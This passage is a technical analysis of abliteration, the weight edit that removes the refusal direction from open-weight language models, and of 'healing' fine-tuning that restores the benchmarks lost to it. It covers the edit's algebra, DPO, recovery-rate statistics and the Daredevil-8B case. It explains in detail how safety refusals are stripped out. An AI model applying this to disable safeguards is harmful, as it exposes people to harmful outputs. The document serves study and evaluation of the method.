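# Fine-tuning to restore capability in language models whose refusal direction has been removed

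## What the edit does to a model, and what healing means

Abliteration edits an open-weight language model, one whose parameters anyone can download, so that it stops refusing requests. Developers usually train such models to decline harmful requests, and abliteration removes that behaviour by arithmetic on the parameters, without further training. The method is based on a finding that Arditi, Obeso and colleagues reported in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024). In the 13 chat models they studied, with up to 72 billion parameters, refusal depended on a single direction in the model's internal state.

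An edited model can score lower than the original on tests of mathematics or general knowledge. Since 2024, some practitioners have therefore followed the edit with ordinary training, which they call healing. Labonne (2024), in *Uncensor any LLM with abliteration*, used the term for a round of training that recovered most of the performance one model had lost in the edit. The reason scores recover is less obvious than the term implies, and it depends on what the edit removes.

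### The residual stream and the refusal direction

A transformer, the architecture behind these models, turns each token (a word or a piece of one) into a vector, that is, a list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. A layer does not replace the vector. It reads the current one, computes something from it and adds the result back:

h_next = h + (what the layer computed)

The running total h is called the residual stream. The Bau Lab, in its class notes, credits the idea to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). After the last layer, the model converts h into a probability for every possible next token.

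Since the layers pass information through this shared vector, it has to contain anything an early layer computes for a later layer to use. *Talking Heads*, a study of two language models, showed that the models write a feature into a small subspace of the stream, a few directions out of many, and that later layers read it from there.

Refusal seems to work in a similar way. Arditi and colleagues ran each model on harmful and on harmless instructions and recorded the residual stream at the end of the prompt, just before the answer begins. They averaged the vectors for each group and subtracted one average from the other. If μ is the harmful mean and ν the harmless mean, the refusal direction is

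r = (μ − ν) / ‖μ − ν‖

Dividing by the length ‖μ − ν‖ gives r a length of one, so the product rᵀh (the two vectors multiplied entry by entry and summed) is the amount of h that lies along r. Each layer and token position yields a candidate for r, and the researchers kept the one that controlled refusal best while changing little else.

Two interventions provide evidence that the difference between the two averages affects refusal rather than merely correlating with it. When the researchers removed r from the residual stream, the models largely stopped refusing harmful instructions. When they added the difference vector on harmless instructions, the models refused those too. For example, Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

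None of this establishes what r represents. Arditi and colleagues use "refusal direction" to describe what the direction does, and allow that it might represent harm, danger, or something with no simple name. They also found much the same pattern in four base models, which have had no chat training and do not refuse. Harmful prompts produced a large component along r, and harmless prompts produced a small one. So the direction apparently existed before refusal did, and safety training made use of it. This matters a good deal for the question of damage, because a direction that predates refusal may have other functions that removing it would also affect.

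### The algebra of the edit

One way to remove r is to intervene while the model runs. At every layer and every token, subtract the part of the vector that lies along r:

h′ = h − r rᵀh

Here rᵀh is a number and r times that number is the unwanted component. What remains is perpendicular to r.

Abliteration gets the same result by changing the weights once. The matrices that matter are those that write to the residual stream. Such a matrix W takes some internal vector t and adds the contribution Wt to the stream. The edit replaces W with

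W′ = W − r rᵀW

and the new contribution is W′t = Wt − r rᵀ(Wt), which is the old contribution with its r component taken out.

The two procedures agree because projection is linear, so removing the r component from a sum is the same as removing it from each term and then adding. The stream is a sum of contributions, beginning with the token's embedding (its initial vector). If every matrix that writes to the stream has been edited, along with any constant terms added to their outputs, then the stream starts with no r component and no layer adds one, which leaves a run-time intervention nothing to subtract. Arditi and colleagues prove this equivalence. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (Glass, Tucker and colleagues, 2026) gives a short version of the same derivation and also describes a weaker edit, W′ = W − a r rᵀW with a between 0 and 1, which reduces the component instead of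 deleting it.

The proof assumes that a matrix's output goes directly into the residual stream. Some newer architectures rescale a layer's output first, and *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) points out that part of the deleted direction then reaches the stream. This happens because rescaling can stretch some coordinates more than others, so a vector that was perpendicular to r may not be perpendicular afterwards.

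### A worked example

Take a residual stream with three dimensions, a refusal direction r = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and a token whose vector is h = (2, 1, 3). The amount of h along r, its projection, is

0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 + 0 × 3 = 2.0

The component to remove is 2.0 × r = (1.2, 1.6, 0), and subtraction leaves h′ = (0.8, −0.6, 3).

Editing the weights gives the same answer. Suppose h was the sum of (1, 0, 1) from the embedding and (1, 1, 2) from a layer. If the layer's input is held fixed, the edited matrices output (0.64, −0.48, 1) and (0.16, −0.12, 2) instead, which add up to (0.8, −0.6, 3).

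A second token, with the vector (1.4, 0.2, 3), has a component of 1.0 along r where the first had 2.0, and is otherwise identical. The edit turns this vector into (0.8, −0.6, 3) as well, so no later layer can recover the difference between the two tokens from it. That difference may have encoded that one request was more harmful than the other, which is what the edit is meant to remove. But the edit removes everything along r, whether or not it relates to refusal. If the model also used that axis to separate, say, a chemistry question from a cooking question, that distinction is lost too.

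Features that only partly overlap with r are damaged less. Suppose the model marks arithmetic questions along (1, 0, 0), a direction unrelated to refusal but not perpendicular to r. The edit turns (1, 0, 0) into (0.64, −0.48, 0). The mark is now a fifth shorter and points in a different direction, so a later layer that reads it along the first coordinate gets 0.64 instead of 1. The edit does not change a feature along (0, 0, 1), which is perpendicular to r.

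The edit also affects the remaining coordinates indirectly, because it shortens h from √14 ≈ 3.74 to √10 ≈ 3.16. Most transformers rescale the stream to a standard size before each layer, so a shorter vector is magnified more. The third coordinate is 3 both before and after the edit, but its ratio to the total length rises from 0.80 to 0.95, so the next layer receives it about 18% stronger than during training. Young lists a shift in activation scale among the edit's known side effects.

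*Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose, 2024) raises a further problem with setting the component to zero, which is that this moves harmless prompts too. Suppose harmless prompts in the toy model average 0.5 along r and harmful ones 2.0. The edit sends both to zero, where the model may seldom have operated. The paper proposes setting the component to the harmless average instead, which here would give (1.1, −0.2, 3). The choice seems to make little difference in most models, but the paper reports one exception. Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, a recurrent network rather than a transformer, produced gibberish when the component was set to zero and coherent text when it was set to the harmless average.

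The three-dimensional example exaggerates these effects, because a working model's residual stream has thousands of dimensions and one direction is normally a small part of it. *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026) removed the refusal direction from six models, and their scores on a test of academic knowledge shifted by no more than 2.1 points. Reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, may lose more. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) found larger losses in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* and concluded that refusal in these models is harder to separate from general ability. The algebra shows that the edit can destroy things unrelated to refusal, but how much it destroys depends on what a given model keeps along r, which has to be measured.

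### Training after the edit, and how to measure its effect

Healing is further training of the edited model to restore lost capability. Two methods come up repeatedly. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) adjusts the model's weights to make each token of a set of example answers more probable. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected, and trains the model to favour the preferred one more strongly than a frozen reference copy does.

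Either kind of fine-tuning can change all the weights or only a small addition to them. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, leaves a matrix W as it is and learns a correction BA, the product of two thin matrices, which is added to W. For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix, a rank-one correction has 2,000 adjustable numbers instead of a million. The edit is also a rank-one change, because it subtracts r rᵀW, the product of the column r and the row rᵀW. In principle, even the smallest LoRA correction could therefore restore exactly what the edit removed from a matrix, but whether training tends to find that correction is an empirical question.

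Researchers often use KL divergence to measure how much the edit has changed a model's probability distribution over the next token. If the original model gives token i the probability pᵢ and the edited one gives it qᵢ, the divergence is the sum of pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ) over all tokens. It is zero when the two distributions are identical. If the original splits its probability 0.9 to 0.1 between two tokens and the edited model splits it 0.8 to 0.2, the divergence is about 0.037. Arditi and colleagues computed it on harmless prompts to reject candidate directions whose removal disturbed ordinary behaviour.

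The measure takes little compute, but practitioners commonly take it only at the first token of the answer. Young found that a low value there did not guarantee a small loss of capability. This is not very surprising, since a model can begin a solution exactly as before and make a mistake several lines later.

Capability itself takes longer to test. Three benchmarks recur in this literature, and *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (2025) uses all of them:

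- GSM8K is a set of about 8,500 school mathematics problems in words, each of which needs several steps of arithmetic.
- MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions from 57 academic subjects.
- HellaSwag asks a model to pick the most plausible continuation of an everyday situation.

Benchmarks differ in how sensitive they are to this damage. On a multiple-choice test such as MMLU, a damaged model still answers correctly as long as it ranks the right option above the others. GSM8K problems take several steps, and *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* singles the benchmark out because a small early error can lead to a wrong answer. If a model gets each of eight independent steps right 99% of the time, it solves 92% of the problems. At 97% per step, it solves 78%. Damage that barely affects a model's MMLU score may therefore clearly lower its GSM8K score.

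Two quantities summarise such results. The capability loss is the original model's score minus the edited model's, in percentage points. The recovery rate is the share of that loss which the healed model, the edited model after further training, has regained:

recovery rate = (healed − edited) / (original − edited)

Suppose the original model scores 70 on a benchmark, the edited model 64 and the healed model 69. The capability loss is 6 points, and healing restores 5 of them, so the recovery rate is 5/6, or 83%. The rate is above 100% if the healed model scores higher than the original, and below zero if it scores lower than the edited model.

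The recovery rate also becomes meaningless when the loss is small. If the original model scores 70%, the edited one 69.5% and the healed one 70.5%, the recovery rate is 200%. But the gain is only one point, and a score of 70% on a thousand questions has a standard error of about 1.4 points. Glass and colleagues had the same problem with a similar ratio. They edited models to give shorter answers, trained them further and computed how much of the change survived. The figure for Qwen3-14B was only 29%, although its answers had grown by only about ten tokens. The model's answers were already short before the edit, so the ratio's denominator was small. A recovery rate should therefore be reported together with the capability loss.

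### Three readings of a recovered score

One explanation for the earlier model's fall from 70 to 64 and recovery to 69 is that training repaired real damage, as the word "healing" implies. In this account, the edit removed something the model used for the benchmark as well as for refusal, and training restored the function, either along r or in some other way.

Others would say that a careful edit leaves little to repair. Arditi and colleagues found most scores of their edited models statistically indistinguishable from the originals', and *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* treats overly aggressive weight changes as the danger. A six-point loss would then be the result of a poorly chosen direction or too strong an edit. The training may well have helped, but it would have been repairing damage that a better edit avoids.

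The five-point gain may also have nothing to do with the edit, since fine-tuning on good examples can raise the score of an undamaged model. Giving the original model the same training would test this. If its score stays at 70, repair is the natural explanation of the gain. If it rises to 75, the healed model is still six points behind, the same gap as before training. The recovery rate is 83% either way, because the formula does not include the trained original's score.

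## The view that training repairs a damaged model

The case for repair rests largely on one experiment from June 2024, which Maxime Labonne described in *Uncensor any LLM with abliteration*. He edited a model called Daredevil-8B, found that its scores had fallen on every benchmark he tried, and trained it further until it recovered most of the loss.

Daredevil-8B is a merge of nine existing variants of Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta. Labonne combined their weights arithmetically, without training. He designed the merge to score as high as possible on MMLU, and in late May 2024 it had the best MMLU score of any 8-billion-parameter model on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking hosted by the model-sharing site Hugging Face. It refused harmful requests until he edited it.

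In a reply under his announcement of *Uncensor any LLM with abliteration*, Labonne listed the performance drop as a limitation of abliteration itself, along with its reliance on a single direction and the lack of high-quality calibration data. To heal the edited model, he trained it with DPO for one pass through about 40,000 preference pairs, and he called the result NeuralDaredevil-8B-abliterated. He reported that this training recovered most of the lost performance, except on GSM8K.

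### Scores at the three stages

Labonne published the models under the account name mlabonne, each with a model card, a page that describes the model and lists its results. The original model's card, *Daredevil-8B*, lists scores on two suites: the six tests of the Open LLM Leaderboard and four tests used by the AI developer Nous Research. The healed model's card, *NeuralDaredevil-8B-abliterated*, also lists scores on both suites. The edited model's card, *Daredevil-8B-abliterated*, gives the Nous scores as text but the leaderboard scores only as an image, and no text copy of them turned up elsewhere.

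| Benchmark | Original | Edited | Healed | Capability loss | Recovery rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| AGIEval | 44.13 | 43.29 | 43.73 | 0.84 | 52% |
| GPT4All | 73.52 | 73.33 | 73.60 | 0.19 | 142% |
| TruthfulQA (Nous) | 59.05 | 57.47 | 59.36 | 1.58 | 120% |
| BigBench | 46.77 | 46.17 | 46.80 | 0.60 | 105% |
| Average of the four | 55.87 | 55.06 | 55.87 | 0.81 | 100% |
| MMLU | 69.24 | not found | 69.10 | unknown | below 100% |
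| GSM8K | 73.54 | not found | 71.80 | unknown | zero or below |
| HellaSwag | 84.50 | not found | 85.05 | unknown | above 100% |
| ARC Challenge | 68.86 | not found | 69.28 | unknown | above 100% |
| WinoGrande | 78.45 | not found | 78.69 | unknown | above 100% |
| TruthfulQA (leaderboard) | 59.89 | not found | 60.00 | unknown | above 100% |

AGIEval consists of questions from human exams, such as law school admission tests. TruthfulQA consists of questions that people may answer wrongly because of common misconceptions. The other unfamiliar names refer to tests, or collections of tests, of commonsense, science and reasoning.

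The bounds in the lower half of the table follow from Labonne's report that the edited model scored lower than the original on every benchmark. Wherever the healed model scores above the original, the recovery rate must therefore exceed 100%, whatever the edited model's exact score. On MMLU, the healed model scores 0.14 points below the original. If the edit had lowered that score by one point, the recovery rate would be 86%.

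He wrote that the healed model "doesn't improve" on GSM8K. Taken literally, this means that the edited model scored at least 71.8, the healed model's score, so the edit lowered the score by at most 1.74 points and the training recovered none of the loss. The healed model solves 23 fewer of the 1,319 test problems than the original. Each of these two scores has a standard error of about 1.2 points, so even the one clear failure of healing in this experiment is close to the size of the noise.

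### Evidence that the training repaired something

Ten scores fell and none rose, which is hard to explain unless the edit did some real damage. If the edit had no effect and each score were equally likely to rise or fall, all ten would fall about once in a thousand tries. The true odds are less extreme, because the tests overlap (TruthfulQA is in both suites) and their results are not independent. Individually, most of the losses are small enough to be chance. TruthfulQA has 817 questions, so a single score has a standard error of up to 1.7 points, and the largest known loss is 1.58 points.

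The gains also resemble the losses. The TruthfulQA score fell the most in the edit and recovered the most in training, the GPT4All score fell and recovered the least, and the average returned to the original model's figure to two decimal places. Training that only improved the model in general would not be expected to produce this match. Part of the resemblance is an artefact, however, because the edited model's score is used to calculate both the loss and the gain. If that score happened to be half a point too low on some test, the loss and the gain on that test would both come out half a point too high. With only four tests, this could account for much of the resemblance.

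A better argument for repair is that it took so little training. Llama 3 learned its abilities from trillions of tokens, and 40,000 pairs of answers cannot teach them again. If such a short run restores a score, the knowledge was presumably still in the weights and the model had become worse at using it.

The three-dimensional example from the previous section shows how training could repair the damage. After the edit, a later layer received the mark for arithmetic questions at a strength of 0.64 instead of 1. Training can correct this by making the layer multiply that value by about 1.56. This small change to the weights would help with every question that carries the mark.

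Some damage is harder to reverse. The two tokens in the example differed only along r, so to separate them again, training would have to make the earlier layers write the distinction elsewhere in the residual stream or along r again. This probably takes more than a rescaling.

### What the DPO loss pulls towards

Whether training finds such corrections depends on what it optimises. For one prompt with a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻, the standard DPO loss is

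loss = −log σ( β [ log(π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻)) ] )

Here π(y⁺) is the probability that the model being trained assigns to the whole preferred answer, given the prompt, and π₀(y⁺) is the probability that the frozen reference model assigns to it. The logarithm of their ratio measures how much training has changed that answer's probability. It is positive if the probability has risen, negative if it has fallen and zero if it is unchanged. The second logarithm measures the same change for the rejected answer.

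The difference between the two logarithms is the margin, which measures how far training has shifted the model towards the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. The constant β scales this margin. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts the result into a number between 0 and 1, and the negative logarithm makes the loss small when that number is close to 1.

At the start of training the model and the reference are identical, so the margin is 0, σ is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If training then raises the log-probability of the preferred answer by 1 and lowers that of the rejected answer by 2, the margin becomes 3. With β at 0.5, chosen for easy arithmetic, σ(1.5) is 0.82 and the loss is 0.20. The gradient from this pair is scaled by 1 − σ, which has dropped from 0.5 to 0.18. DPO makes smaller updates for a pair once it has separated the two answers, which is one reason to expect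 it to change a model gently.

However, the loss depends only on the margin. If the log-probability of the preferred answer had fallen by 1 and that of the rejected answer by 4, the margin would again be 3 and the loss would be the same. DPO can therefore reduce its loss without making good answers more probable.

The reference model, π₀, is usually a copy of the model at the start of training, and Labonne started from the edited model. The original model is not in the formula, so no term in the loss pulls the model being trained towards it. If anything, the reference keeps that model close to its damaged state.

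An idealised case makes this more exact. Assume that the preferences reflect an underlying score s(y) for every answer, and that there is enough data and training to reach the lowest possible loss. The resulting model is then

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(s(y)/β)

which is the reference model with each answer's probability scaled up or down according to its score. Suppose the original gave a correct answer 90% and a wrong one 10%, odds of 9 to 1, and that the edit reduced this to 60% and 40%, odds of 1.5 to 1. To restore the original odds, the preference data must favour the correct answer strongly enough to supply a factor of 6. If the data favour neither answer, s is the same for both and the odds stay at 1.5 to 1, with the damage fully preserved.

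So any recovery has to come from the preference data. This is compatible with repair, because real training changes weights that all prompts share rather than adjusting each answer separately. If the damage made the model worse at telling preferred answers from rejected ones in the training pairs, correcting it would lower the loss, and the benefit could extend to questions unlike any in the data. But any other change that widened the margin between preferred and rejected answers by the same amount would lower the loss just as much, including changes unrelated to the edit.

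### Labonne's choice of DPO and the GSM8K exception

Labonne chose DPO partly because he thought another round of SFT would probably break the model's performance. In *Uncensor any LLM with abliteration*, he described Llama 3 8B Instruct, like most fine-tuned models, as brittle under SFT. DPO seemed light enough to avoid this damage, but he reported no SFT run for comparison.

The two loss functions give it some support. SFT minimises −log π(y) on the example answers, with no reference model in the formula, so it keeps pushing the model towards the examples' wording, style and errors for as long as training lasts. *Gemma 4 E4B*, DreamFast's comparison of 23 public variants of a small Google model, includes two unedited models that other developers had trained by SFT on the written reasoning of stronger systems. They scored 3.6 and 17.1 points below the original on GSM8K. These results show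 that SFT can do this kind of harm, but the data and model were different, so they don't show whether it would have harmed Daredevil-8B. SFT may also bring back refusal, as Glass and colleagues found.

For GSM8K, Labonne suggested that the preference data might need more mathematics, but he did not report testing this. His guess fits the algebra above, which gives no reason to expect training to restore the odds of a correct calculation if none of the pairs involve calculation.

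The uneven recovery fits the idea of repair less well. If the edit had damaged one general mechanism and training had repaired it, mathematics should have recovered along with everything else, regardless of what the preference pairs covered. Recovery that depends on which subjects the data cover looks more like practice. A defender of repair could reply that the edit may have caused several separate kinds of damage, and that the preference pairs addressed only some of them. GSM8K is also the test on which small remaining errors would add up over several steps. The gap of 23 problems is too small to decide between these explanations.

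### The limits of one run

Labonne ran the repair training on the edited Daredevil-8B only once. A second run with the training pairs in a different order might have changed several of the scores by as much as the edit did. He also did not train the original model the same way for comparison. The edit lowered the average score by 0.81 points, which left very little for any training to restore.

Daredevil-8B is also an unusual case, because Labonne made it by merging nine separately trained models, and nobody had trained the merged model before the edit. Some of the flaws that DPO corrected may have been caused by the merge rather than by the edit. Labonne also designed the merge to maximise MMLU, so the model's original score on that test may have slightly overstated its ability. If so, almost any change to the weights would have lowered the score.

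Some of the damage that Labonne repaired may have been avoidable. He chose the refusal direction by reading the edited model's answers to four harmful instructions. Arditi and colleagues had also rejected candidate directions that disturbed the model's behaviour on harmless prompts, a check that Labonne's article does not describe.

More recent edits often leave less damage to heal. Young tested eight edited models released by other developers. Four of them refused less than the best version Young had made from the same original, and their average capability had changed by no more than a point. Large losses still occur, however. When Young corrected one editing method for the rescaling that some newer architectures apply to a layer's output, the method removed more of the refusal but lowered average capability by 21.4 points in Gemma-4-31B and 8.1 points in OLMo-2-32B. Those losses are well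 above the noise, so a healing experiment on either model would give a meaningful recovery rate.

### Other reported cases

Few other reports give scores for all three stages. But retraining a network after removing part of it is an older idea than abliteration, and it has worked well elsewhere. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) describes experiments on VGG-19, an image classifier. The researchers removed a quarter of the filters (small pattern detectors) in one of two layers and then retrained the network. After one pass through the data, accuracy was within one percentage point of the original, and further passes added little. They also repeated the cycle until about 80% of a layer's filters were gone, and accuracy still rose quickly in the first pass of every round.

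VGG-19's accuracy followed roughly the pattern expected of repair. It dropped clearly, recovered quickly and generally stayed just below its starting point, although the researchers stopped while it was still rising slowly. The comparison with Daredevil-8B is limited because VGG-19 had one task and was retrained on exactly that task, whereas Labonne's preference pairs had no such direct connection with the benchmarks.

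The closest parallel to Labonne's Daredevil-8B experiment is another of his own, apparently slightly earlier. *Llama-3-8B-Instruct-abliterated-dpomix* (mlabonne) describes a version of Meta's Llama 3 8B chat model edited by the developer failspy, whom Labonne credits with coining "abliteration". Labonne trained the edited model on the same preference data that he used for Daredevil-8B.

| Benchmark | Original | Edited | Healed | Capability loss | Recovery rate |
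|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| AGIEval | 41.22 | 40.23 | 41.60 | 0.99 | 138% |
| GPT4All | 69.86 | 69.50 | 69.95 | 0.36 | 125% |
| TruthfulQA | 51.65 | 52.44 | 54.22 | −0.79 | no loss |
| BigBench | 42.64 | 42.69 | 43.26 | −0.05 | no loss |
| Average of the four | 51.34 | 51.21 | 52.26 | 0.13 | 808% |

Labonne adds that the training recovered the MMLU score lost in the edit, but the card has no MMLU figures.

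AGIEval and GPT4All scores fell after the edit and fully recovered after training, as the repair view predicts. The average recovery rate is as high as 808% only because it was calculated by dividing by a loss of 0.13 points. The TruthfulQA result is the most informative. The edit had raised that score, so there was no loss to repair, yet training raised it by another 1.78 points. Daredevil-8B gained almost the same amount on TruthfulQA, 1.89 points, but in that case the gain looked like recovery.

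This weakens the main experiment. TruthfulQA accounted for 1.89 of the 3.23 points that the edited Daredevil-8B gained across the four Nous tests, so more than half of the apparent recovery came from a test on which the same data also improved a model that had lost nothing. Without TruthfulQA, the recovery rate for Daredevil-8B falls from 100% to 82%. That is still substantial, but the loss it is measured against averages about half a point per test.

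Further training can also move benchmark scores in opposite directions, so a single benchmark can suggest a complete recovery even when the model scores below the original on others. DreamFast tested one model that had been edited and then fine-tuned for role play, not to restore capability. It scored 5.6 points above the original on HellaSwag, but 5.7 below it on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and 6.8 below it on GSM8K.

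In another case, recovery can explain only a small part of the gain. Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.87 on a set of 20 benign chemistry tasks before the edit and 0.81 after it. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (2026) concludes that fine-tuning then raised the edited model's performance far above the original's.

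## The view that the gain is ordinary fine-tuning gain

Healing could raise a model's score without repairing any damage, because the same training might have raised the original model's score just as much. When the fine-tuned model scores well above the original, as on the benign chemistry tasks in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs*, at least part of the gain is ordinary learning.

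Labonne's healed models are harder to interpret. They scored close to the original model, and either full repair or a modest gain from ordinary fine-tuning would produce that result.

### The four-cell comparison

The missing number is the original model's score after the same training. Adding it gives four cells, filled here with hypothetical scores:

| | Before training | After training | Gain |
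|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Original model | 70 | 74 | 4 |
| Edited model | 64 | 69 | 5 |
| Gap between them | 6 | 5 | |

The recovery rate is 83%, but the original gained 4 points from the same training, so 4 of the edited model's 5 points need no repair to explain them. The gap between the edited and unedited models has closed by only 1 point of 6. In general,

repair = (healed − edited) − (trained original − original)

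which equals the gap before training minus the gap after it. Statisticians call this a difference in differences.

The control can also show that the recovery rate understates the repair. If the training had lowered the original model's score from 70 to 68, the healed model's 69 would be higher than the trained original's score, and the repair would be 7 points.

The formula holds only if, without any repair, training would add the same number of points to both models. It may add more to the edited model, which makes more mistakes and so has more to correct. In the example, training removed 4 of the original's 30 errors per hundred questions, or 13%. If it also removed 13% of the edited model's 36 errors, that model would reach 68.8 without any repair, and the apparent repair would shrink from 1 point to 0.2.

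*Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) describes an existing practice called train-before-test, in which researchers give models the same training before comparing them. This keeps a model from ranking higher merely because it has had more practice at the kind of task in the test. Fine-tuning one model on different reasoning datasets can also produce substantially different scores, according to the paper. The amount of repair in a four-cell comparison may likewise depend on the training data, so results from one dataset would not be conclusive.

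The speed of learning could provide a second check. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023), researchers fine-tuned models until they could no longer handle texts with a twist, then trained them on such texts again. These models learned from fewer examples than a control model that had never seen a twist, and they reached a lower loss. For a healed model, this check would compare the edited model with the original under the same training. If the edited model gained most of its points early while the original improved slowly throughout, the early gain would look more like repair.

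A search found no healing experiment that measured capability and also trained the original model as a control. Glass and colleagues came closest, measuring the edited and unedited models before and after SFT, but for refusal instead of capability. In SOLAR-10.7B, one of their five models, the edit cut the refusal rate on harmful prompts from 60% to 4%, and SFT raised it to 62%, a recovery of 104% relative to the original model before SFT. But the same SFT raised the unedited model's refusal rate from 60% to 79%, so the gap between the two models narrowed from 56 points to 17, a recovery of about 70%.

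In the other four models, SFT changed the unedited version's refusal rate by at most 3 points, and the control makes little difference. The unedited versions already refused at least 96% of the harmful prompts, so their rates could hardly rise. An unedited model usually has more room to improve on capability benchmarks.

### The same preference data on undamaged models

Labonne's experiment did not include DPO on an unedited model, but *When Data is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) provides a rough substitute. It compares five public preference datasets, including the one Labonne used for healing. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues applied DPO with that dataset to unedited versions of two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, that had already undergone SFT.

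| Benchmark | Change in Llama-3.1-8B | Change in Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Average of 14 tests | +2.00 | +1.97 |
| GSM8K | +5.77 | +6.06 |
| TruthfulQA | +5.42 | +1.89 |
| ARC Challenge | +1.96 | +0.85 |
| MMLU | +0.01 | +0.71 |
| HellaSwag | −0.33 | +0.22 |
| WinoGrande | −2.13 | −1.11 |

Both averages rose by about two points, although there was no edit to recover from. The edit had lowered Daredevil-8B's score by 0.81 points, on a different set of tests. If the same training would have added 0.81 points to the original Daredevil-8B, ordinary gain would explain the whole recovery. The trained original would have scored 56.68 against the healed model's 55.87, the same 0.81-point gap as before the training.

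Daredevil-8B might not have gained that much. Djuhera and colleagues started from models without preference training, whereas Daredevil-8B combined existing Llama 3 variants, some of which had probably already had it. The gain also varied between the other models they tested. OLMo-2-1B gained 2.39 points on average, Instella-3B 0.16 and SmolLM-2-1.7B 0.01.

These results count against Labonne's explanation that GSM8K was an exception because the preference data contained too little mathematics. Djuhera and colleagues classified 29% of the pairs as mathematics, and training on the whole set raised GSM8K scores by about six points in both models.

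Preference training does not always raise GSM8K scores. *WPO* (2024) reports scores below the starting model's in every setting tested. In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026), DPO raised the GSM8K score of Llama 3 8B from 47.5 to 52.5 but lowered another model's from 38.5 to 30.5. The training itself may therefore have kept the healed model's GSM8K score from recovering. If the same training would have lowered the original Daredevil-8B from 73.5 to 71.8, the healed model's 71.8 would mean that it had caught up completely. Without the control, nobody can tell whether this happened or the training repaired nothing.

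The other benchmarks show a more regular pattern. *SimPO* (2024) compared several methods of preference training and found that TruthfulQA scores rose consistently, ARC and HellaSwag scores generally improved, and MMLU scores fell slightly. In mlabonne's published leaderboard scores, the healed Daredevil-8B differs from the original in the same directions as in *SimPO* on all four tests, by at most 0.55 points. Repair alone would not be expected to raise scores above the original's. The differences are small enough to be chance, but ordinary preference training might also produce them.

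### Error in the recovery rate

Mistral-7B provides a real case of a loss too small for a meaningful recovery rate. In *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods*, one edit lowered its GSM8K score from 48.52% to 47.61%, a loss of 12 problems out of 1,319. Suppose that someone healed this model and it then scored 49.0%. The recovery rate would be

(49.0 − 47.61) / (48.52 − 47.61) = 1.39 / 0.91 = 153%

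Each of these scores has a standard error of about 1.3 points, which is larger than the loss. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of the difference between two independently measured scores as

SE = √(SE_A² + SE_B²)

For Mistral-7B, the standard error of the loss is √(1.3² + 1.3²), or about 1.84 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so it runs from −2.7 to 4.5 points. The gain of 1.39 points would be a 31% recovery if the true loss were 4.5 points, and a 1,390% recovery if it were 0.1. If the true loss were zero, the recovery rate would be undefined, and if it were negative, there would be no loss to recover.

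The same study also suggests that such changes mean little. Removing the refusal direction from a different model, Yi-1.5-9B, raised its GSM8K score by 1.51 points without any training. That is more than the hypothetical healed Mistral-7B gained from training, and the edit presumably did not teach Yi arithmetic. *evalci* (2026) notes that even a two-point gap is often within the noise on a benchmark of a few thousand questions, and GSM8K's test set is smaller than that.

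Comparing the models question by question reduces the standard error, because both answer the same problems and tend to get the same ones wrong. Suppose the edit turned 60 of Mistral-7B's right answers wrong and 48 of its wrong answers right. The net loss is again 12 problems, with a standard error of about √(60 + 48), or 10.4 problems. The standard error is now 0.8 percentage points instead of 1.84, but a loss of 0.91 points is still barely more than one standard error. The calculation also needs the result for every question, but Labonne's model cards list only total scores.

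*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates noise due to the choice of questions from noise due to variation in a model's answers to the same question. Averaging several attempts at each question reduces the second kind. Combined with paired comparison, this can make it possible to detect differences several times smaller.

Selection also biases the measured gain upward, because developers have more reason to heal an edited model when it has scored badly, and some bad scores are partly bad luck. Such a model would tend to score higher on a second test even without training. A null test would measure this effect. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses a null test that compares two samples from the same model, so any difference must be noise. The equivalent for healing is to test the edited model twice, without training it in between,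 and calculate the "recovery" between the two runs.

The published error bars may be too narrow. The same paper cites Messing (2026), who found that standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small. If this applied to Mistral-7B, its true standard error would be between 2.2 and 3.3 points instead of 1.3. An error bar on a benchmark score also leaves out variation between training runs, which can only be measured by repeating the training.

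The four-cell comparison removes the bias from ordinary gain but adds noise, since it combines four scores instead of two. If each score has an independent standard error of 1.3 points, the estimated repair has a standard error of 2.6 points. The one point of repair in the hypothetical example would have a confidence interval from −4.1 to 6.1, which includes both no repair and full repair of the six-point loss. A convincing test would need paired results, several benchmarks or a much larger loss. *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* reports a suitable case, in which another edit lowered the GSM8K score of Yi-1.5-9B by 18.81 points. With a loss that large, even unpaired results would be enough to show whether training had repaired most of the damage or almost none.

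### Benchmark-like data and answer formats

A benchmark score can also rise without any gain in the ability it is meant to measure. The simplest cause is training data that contain the test questions or close copies of them. *Task Contamination* (2023) searched the training data of Alpaca and Vicuna, two fine-tuned versions of Meta's early LLaMA model, for examples of the tasks in its tests. Both models had improved over LLaMA on tasks with more than one such example.

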